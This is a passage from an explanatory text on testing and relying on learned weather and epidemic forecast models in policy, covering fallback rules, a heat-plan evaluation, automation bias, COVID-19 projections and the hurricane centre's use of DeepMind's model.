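A weather service can also run a physics-based model beside the learned one, as ECMWF does, and investigate when they disagree. This check can warn of a failure before the outcome is known, and it can catch failures that an input alarm misses. When FuXi forecast too little rain for Dubai in April 2024, ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the event quite accurately.

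Disagreement between the two models doesn't show which one is wrong. A service that always trusted the physics-based model when the two disagreed would have made the worse choice before London's record heat in July 2022. Both models can also be wrong at the same time, because they start from the same analysis and an error in it affects both.

Climate modelers can similarly check an emulator by rerunning a few cases in the original simulator, but like the perfect-model test, this can't reveal errors in the simulator itself. Epidemic forecasters rarely have a trusted simulator, but they can compare a complicated model with a baseline that predicts no change.

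An alarm is of little use unless the forecasting service has already decided how to respond. A *fallback rule* specifies the response, such as switching to another model, widening the forecast intervals or stopping publication. The CDC withdrew COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021, 13 months after fewer than half of outcomes had fallen inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. A written rule could have prompted an earlier decision. It could also have led the CDC to withdraw and restore the forecasts several times, because their reliability recovered between waves. Users may find that harder to follow than a single decision.

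Switching to a fallback model helps only if it improves the forecast, and after a single bad week the fallback may be no more reliable than the original. The fallback also has to be maintained, so a weather service that plans to rely on its simulator in an emergency has to keep paying for it.

### Testing a forecast for the heat plan

Suppose the city wants to base its heat plan on a new learned ensemble. It should first write down the ensemble's purpose, which is to give, three days ahead and by 6 a.m., the probability that the temperature at the city's weather station will exceed 40°C. As before, the city acts when that probability is above 10%.

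Like a bank that buys a model from a vendor, the city can't redesign the model, but it can ask about conceptual soundness. It would want to know which scores the developers trained the model on, whether the training data include 44°C days in places with a similar climate, and which years the data cover. Those years limit which summers the city can use for an independent test. If the developers used data up to 2022, as they did for the first version of AIFS, a test on thirty past summers would mostly use weather from the training data. Only the four summers from 2023 to 2026 would fall outside it.

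For those summers, the city should use forecasts that start from the analysis available on the day, and score them against its own station. It can then total the plan's costs, counting 1 for each activation and 10 for each missed dangerous day. In a summer of 92 days with five dangerous ones, never activating the plan costs 50, and perfect foresight costs 5. If the old forecast led to 12 activations and caught three of the dangerous days, it cost 12 + 20 = 32. If the new one led to 20 activations and caught four, it cost 20 + 10 = 30. The new forecast is slightly better despite nearly twice as many false alarms, but one more missed day would make it worse than the old one.

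A poor model can easily pass a test with so few dangerous days. Suppose a good model gives a warning on 90% of dangerous days and a poor one on 60%, and the city requires warnings on at least 80% of the dangerous days in the test.

| Dangerous days in the test | Chance that the good model passes | Chance that the poor model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one summer) | 92% | 34% |
| 20 (four summers) | 96% | 5% |
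| 30 (six summers) | 97% | 2% |

These figures treat each day as a separate test. Dangerous days cluster in heatwaves, so four summers might contain only six or seven independent events, which makes the test weaker. The city can get more evidence by pooling results from other cities with similar summers.

It should then run the new forecast for a summer without acting on it, recording each day's probability in advance. This carries little risk because the old forecast stays in use. Somebody outside the project, perhaps from the national weather service, should have the authority to delay the switch if the results are poor.

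Once the forecast is in use, the city can keep running the physics-based ensemble as a check. It could simply activate the plan if either ensemble gives a probability above 10%. This will cause more false alarms, but it is worthwhile as long as more than one in ten of the extra activations falls on a dangerous day. The city can check this from its records.

At least part of the sequence of tests should be repeated for each new version of the model. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade came just before the northern summer, so a city that had tested the previous version would have had only a few weeks to examine test forecasts from the new one.

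None of these checks would show that 40°C had become the wrong trigger, for instance because more elderly people were living alone. Hospital admissions would provide that evidence, but the heat plan itself lowers them.

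## How much forecasters and officials rely on model output

Even a forecast that passes every test can lead to bad decisions if people rely on it too much or too little. *Overreliance* means acting on a forecast more than its reliability warrants, and *underuse* means acting on it less than its reliability warrants. Both can affect how the city uses its heat plan. As before, activating the plan costs 1, a dangerous day without it costs 10, and the city activates it when the probability of dangerous heat is above 10%.

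### The same loss from trust and from doubt

On Monday the forecast gives a 5% chance of dangerous heat, but in the past such heat has followed 20% of the forecasts that gave 5%. The city trusts the forecast and doesn't activate the plan, so it has an expected loss of 2, when activating the plan would have meant a loss of 1. On Thursday the forecast gives a 20% chance, which is accurate, but the emergency manager doesn't trust the new model and doesn't activate the plan. The city again has an expected loss of 2 instead of 1.

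City officials trusted the forecast too much on Monday, and their scepticism caused the loss on Thursday, so general advice to trust models more, or to trust them less, can't fix both mistakes. Officials need to know how reliable this forecast has been on similar days.

Whether the city relied too much on the forecast on Monday depends on what it could have known. If the forecast is calibrated, 20 days with a stated 5% chance of danger should include one dangerous day on average and, assuming the days are independent, would include four or more less than 2% of the time. A city that has seen four dangerous days in 20 and still takes 5% literally is relying on the forecast too much. If the forecast had been calibrated until that week, the city was mostly unlucky. Rather than ignore a bad forecast, the city can treat a stated 5% as 20% until the developers correct the model.

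An institution can also limit its reliance on a model by design. The European Central Bank, for example, uses its forest model of inflation only to check staff projections.

### Experiments on people who use forecasts

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid despite better information, or to miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students who had the same working instruments but no aid missed 3% of those events.

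Professionals may rely on algorithms too little. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. A scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had just made headlines, which may have affected the result. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) found that policymakers paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals when they revised their beliefs about development programmes in response to new results. An official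 who treated forecasts the same way would respond similarly to a narrow interval and a very wide one.

The way a forecast is presented also affects how people use it. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had students decide each night whether to salt icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and they lost less trust in the forecast after it was wrong. A Met Office review of 25 years of research, described in WMO's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026), also finds that probabilities can improve decisions. The review's author told Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, that people seem able to understand probabilities, contrary to a common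 assumption.

None of these experiments studied officials using a learned weather or epidemic model to issue real warnings. There is little direct evidence on policymakers, and most of it comes from case histories. These can show which model officials cited, but rarely what they would have done without it.

### COVID-19 projections in government, 2020

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published projections from a model that simulated individual people moving between homes, schools and workplaces. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. Measures that slowed the epidemic without stopping it might halve the deaths, but patients would still overwhelm intensive care. The same day, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential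 contact, and a week later it announced a lockdown.

The Imperial report was one of several influences on policy, though many accounts credit it with the change. Ministers and their advisers were also looking at Italy's overcrowded hospitals, rising British cases and similar results from other modelling teams, and nobody can now tell how much each one mattered. The report's figure of 510,000 deaths was a conditional projection for a situation that Ferguson's team itself considered unlikely, so critics who later called it a failed forecast misread it.

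The early data-driven model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, is a better example of overreliance. IHME fitted a curve to deaths so far and based its later shape largely on places where deaths had already peaked, above all Wuhan. The curve fell about as fast as it rose, so IHME was in effect assuming that American states would control the virus roughly as Wuhan had.

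White House officials drew on IHME's model, among others, when they presented a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 US deaths on 31 March. About a week later, IHME lowered its central estimate to roughly 60,000 deaths by early August, and President Trump soon cited a similar number. Reported deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August.

As early as April 2020, Roman Marchant and colleagues checked the IHME model's next-day forecasts of deaths in each state and found that as many as 70% of the outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals. Anyone who knew this had no reason to rely on the model's forecast for August. IHME widened its intervals and later replaced the method, but a forecast with a definite peak and end probably appealed to officials more than one that showed the real uncertainty would have. It is still unclear whether any particular decision would have been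 different without the model.

### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

US hurricane forecasting has much better records, because the National Hurricane Center scores its official forecast against every major model after each season. At the start of the 2025 season, the centre had little evidence on how far to trust AI. Its director said in FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool* that this would be a year to evaluate the new models, which were not yet part of the *consensus*, the multi-model average that forecasters rely on most. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the season forecasters did not know how much weight to give Google DeepMind's model.

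The table shows average errors in forecast storm positions for 2025, taken from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) and converted to kilometres. Each row compares forecasts of the same storms at the same times.

| Basin and range | Official forecast | DeepMind | Simple consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 | 49 | 67 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 183 |
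| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 351 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 120 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 238 |

If forecasters had copied DeepMind's track, their track errors would have been 18% smaller three days ahead in the Atlantic and 22% smaller five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. In hindsight, they seem to have underused the model, but it had no operational record when the season began, and it became available too late for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific. The five-day Atlantic comparison uses 59 forecasts, many made six hours apart for the same storm.

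The centre has sometimes claimed more for its own forecast than the scores support. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (February 2026), Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. In the Atlantic, that is true of the models with a full record for 2023 to 2025. But in 2025, DeepMind's model had a lower track error than the official forecast at seven of the eight forecast ranges in the Atlantic and six of the eight in the eastern Pacific.

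#### How much weight to give it

For 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to the simple track consensus. National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists six members, which count equally, so DeepMind gets a sixth of the weight when all six are available. The best weight depends on the errors of DeepMind (a) and of the older consensus (b), and on the correlation r between them:

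w = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

DeepMind's three-day Atlantic error was 123 km and the consensus error was 183 km. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between them, the best weight for DeepMind would have been 0.92. A weight of one sixth would have cut the consensus error only to about 166 km. The smaller weight would be safer if the two errors were swapped the next season, giving an error of about 123 km, compared with about 174 km for a weight of 0.92. One season is too short to rule out some movement in that direction.

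Forecasters use their own judgement in the official forecast, so they can give DeepMind's model more weight than the consensus does. They apparently didn't give it enough weight to match its accuracy. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In October, the model forecast from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models predicted Louisiana. Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the 2026 evidence comes mostly from the Pacific.

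#### Consistency

Some of the gap is deliberate, because forecasters change their track gradually until they are sure a shift in the models is real. Lowry says the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy by doing this. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, shifted much more than the official ones at first, though their average error was lower.

A county that has to order an evacuation benefits from a steady forecast. If the forecast crosses the county's evacuation threshold, falls back and crosses it again, the county may pay for two evacuations and find that fewer people leave the second time. But adjusting the forecast gradually delays the response when the change is real. Bernanke criticised the Bank of England for a similar habit of making small changes to its previous forecast.

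Published track errors can't show how much of the gap comes from this policy and how much from underuse. The centre could find out by smoothing DeepMind's tracks as much as it smooths its own and scoring them again. If the smoothed tracks were still more accurate than the centre's, forecasters would have good reason to follow DeepMind's more closely.

#### Where forecasters still add something

By contrast, the official forecast of wind speed in 2025 was about as good as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and better at every forecast range in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast also did better on strength for Isaias. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the centre caught more cases of rapid intensification than the models did, but that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence about DeepMind's model.

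An AI model can be good at one part of a forecast and poor at another, so trusting "AI" as a category would be a mistake. Lowry reports that ECMWF's learned model was excellent on storm tracks in 2025 but worse on strength than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, but it does not yet apply to the ensemble that forecasters mostly use. A forecaster might reasonably follow this model's track closely and disregard its wind speeds. Staff training already makes such distinctions. In *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi rates AI models as good for track and strength but poor for analysing the environment around a storm.

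Some specialists are wary of relying on the model because they can't see why it is right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable. After two good seasons the model is still worth using, but not knowing why it is right leaves forecasters with little warning of which storm it will get badly wrong.

The hurricane centre's public forecasts include a *cone* that shows where a storm's centre may go. It sizes the cone so that two thirds of its official forecast errors from the past five years would fall inside. When forecasts improve quickly, the cone therefore stays too wide for several years, and people who read it literally will think the forecast is less certain than it is. For 2026, the cone shrank by up to 8% in the Atlantic.

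### What the public thinks of AI forecasts

The Met Office asked more than 6,000 UK adults how confident they would be in using different kinds of forecast for decisions. About 80% would be confident with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with AI ones, according to its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, from August 2026, gives higher totals of 88% and 49%, but the gap is nearly the same. It also reports that 30% were "very confident" in the traditional method and 11% in machine learning.

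Much of the lower confidence in AI weather forecasts comes from unfamiliarity. The Met Office doesn't yet issue forecasts from AI models alone, so people were judging something they had probably never knowingly used. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and 45% thought AI forecasts would be. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* also reports that about a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based ones. Among people with an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, which reduces the gap from 33 percentage points to about 22. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the attitude "rational scepticism", which seems fair for people with no track record to judge by.

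Stated confidence is also a poor predictor of behaviour. After the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people in the area said they knew about it, and 97% of those said they acted on it. Nobody has measured whether they would have done less if the warning had come from an AI model.

A better forecast could do less good if people are less willing to act on it because it uses AI. Suppose the old forecast catches three of five dangerous days and 90% of residents act on its warnings. Residents then take precautions in 54% of the cases where they should. If a new forecast catches four of the five days but only 60% of residents act on its warnings because they distrust AI, the figure falls to 48%. A weather service could avoid the problem by not mentioning the AI, but people who found out after a missed heatwave might then distrust its other warnings too. The Met Office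 instead plans to publish evidence of how the new methods perform and to repeat the survey.

### When several models agree

Officials often gain confidence when several models give the same answer. This agreement should raise their confidence less if the models tend to make the same errors.

Before looking at any model, the city puts the chance of dangerous heat on Saturday at 30%. Each of three models wrongly forecasts a mild day 40% of the time when dangerous heat is coming, and correctly forecasts one 90% of the time when it isn't. All three forecast a mild day. If their errors are independent, the chance of dangerous heat is

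0.3 × 0.4³ / (0.3 × 0.4³ + 0.7 × 0.9³) = 3.6%

and the city can leave the plan off. At the other extreme, if the three always give the same forecast, the second and third add nothing and the chance is 16%.

Models with similar training lie somewhere between. Let the three share a single forecast half the time and forecast independently otherwise, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. On a dangerous day, all three then forecast mild weather with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.232. On a mild day the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.815. The chance of dangerous heat comes to

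0.3 × 0.232 / (0.3 × 0.232 + 0.7 × 0.815) = 10.9%

The city should activate the plan, even though all three models forecast a mild day.

Adding more models of the same kind helps very little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the COVID-19 hub, the average of any number of equally good models is less accurate than the average of two whose errors are independent.

Learned weather models mostly train on ERA5 and tend to miss the same record-breaking events, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between a learned model and a simulator. Hogsett says learned models and simulators make different types of errors, which helps forecasters see the full range of possible outcomes. But he goes too far when he calls AI models independent guidance, since most of them share their starting analysis with a simulator.

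### What a service loses by cutting simulators or forecasters

A simulator that is somewhat worse on average than a learned model can still improve decisions if it fails on different days, and most learned models can't run without a simulator. A government that compares average scores might still conclude that it can stop paying for a simulator, or for some of its forecasters, but the calculation about agreement is one argument against doing so. The head of the UK Met Office took a similar position in ECMWF's *AI weather forecasts can't stand alone for now*.

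Such comparisons can overlook the role of observations. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, which they attribute to the extra data that aircraft and other instruments collect near threatening storms. A learned model also benefits from those data, but its low running cost doesn't include the cost of the aircraft.

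The case for keeping human forecasters is harder to make with accuracy figures because DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than they did two years running. Forecasters still do better at predicting storm strength, keeping forecasts steady, and turning a storm track into a warning about floods or surge. They also decide what to do when a model fails, and they need practice for that. In interviews that McGovern (2025) presented, US forecasters worried about using AI beyond its training data, lacking hands-on experience with it, and losing their place in the forecasting process. Such worries go back to at least 1977, when Leonard Snellman of the National Weather Service coined the term "meteorological cancer" for forecasters' tendency to pass on computer guidance without doing meteorology themselves.

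Evidence that AI erodes skill comes mainly from outside forecasting. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of the procedures they did without it, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of weather forecasters. A weather service could do one at little expense by having staff make a few practice forecasts each month without AI guidance and tracking their scores.

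### Countries with small weather services

These arguments assume that a country already has simulators and forecasters it could cut. Many poor countries can't afford a supercomputer, and their alternative to a learned model may be a coarse global forecast not adapted to local needs. A small agency can run a trained model on a single graphics processor.

Although India has a strong weather service of its own, its agriculture ministry texted model-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. The forecasts combined two models, NeuralGCM and AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records, and extended up to four weeks ahead. Farmers need to know when steady rain will start because they can lose their seed if they sow too early and the rain stops. The monsoon's advance stalled for about three weeks that year, and according to Google the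 forecasts showed the pause.

In telephone surveys in two of the states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. The surveys had no comparison group and did not measure harvests or incomes, so they show that many farmers relied on the forecasts but not whether those farmers benefited. Better evidence comes from an earlier trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues, who randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast or not. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops, which suggests that farmers can use such forecasts sensibly. The forecast in that trial did not come from a neural network, so the trial is evidence for monsoon forecasts in general.

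People can have access to a forecast without knowing how far to trust it. Where weather stations are sparse, the training data are less accurate and there are fewer measurements for testing the forecast. A weather service in such a country may be unable to tell whether an event forecast at 5% really has a 20% chance of happening. Farmers with no savings also lose more from a wrong forecast than a city does. Some of the money saved by using cheap models would be well spent on rain gauges and local staff to check the forecasts.

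### Conditions for using a simulation in policy

Models of human behavior raise further questions because the people they represent have a stake in how officials use them. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three preconditions for simulations in which copies of a language model play the members of a population. They want the preconditions to be strict because nobody can check a simulation against policies that no government has tried, and because people can use an accurate simulation for harmful purposes. For example, a model of the crowd at a large event could improve evacuation plans or help an attacker cause more harm.

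The preconditions are:

- Officials should not treat a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical result. Before it plays a significant role in policy, its developers should check it against what those communities report, involve them in producing the data, and state what it can't capture.
- Developers should not simulate a population without its participation. This means a say in the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and a formal chance to contest the interpretation afterwards.
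- Nobody should simulate without accountability. An official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated it. The commissioning party should not control the validation, and affected people need a way to challenge the result.

Residents' participation in training would achieve little for a weather model, which doesn't simulate them, but it matters more for a model of heat-related hospital admissions. If people in one district avoid hospital because they can't pay, the records will show few admissions there, and officials using a model trained on those records may put cooling centres elsewhere. A test on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because those records omit the same people, but residents could quickly point it out.

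Luo and colleagues count any divergence between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That is too strong for weather the community has never seen, and for epidemics, where people can't observe most of the infections around them. A divergence is a good reason to investigate, since either the model or the reports may be wrong.

### Who answers for a failure

The accountability condition applies to every model in this field. Luo and colleagues warn that the developer, the agency that commissions a model and the official who acts on it can each blame the others. Courts only partly solve this problem. In one case, lobstermen drowned in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast after one of its buoys malfunctioned. Their families won an award, but a US appeals court overturned it in *Brown v. United States* (1986), holding that the law shields the government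 from liability for its choices about how to run such a service.

Italian courts held an official responsible for the advice he gave the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter for reassuring the people of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake, which killed more than 300. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld the conviction of the official, who had said in a television interview that there was no danger.

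Criminal trials are a crude way to assign responsibility, and fear of them could push forecasters to exaggerate every risk. A city can do better by agreeing before the summer who is responsible for what. The developer is responsible for disclosing the training data and known weaknesses, the weather service for the calibration of the probabilities it issues, and the city for its threshold and for acting when the forecast exceeds it. If the weather service gave a probability of 5% when it should have been 20%, the service has to explain why its monitoring missed the error, and the city has to explain its decision only if it had been told of the error. If the city ignored a well-calibrated forecast of 20%, only the city has to explain. Residents can hold the weather service or the city to this only if the city keeps a public log of each morning's probability, the city's decision and the name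 of the person who made it.
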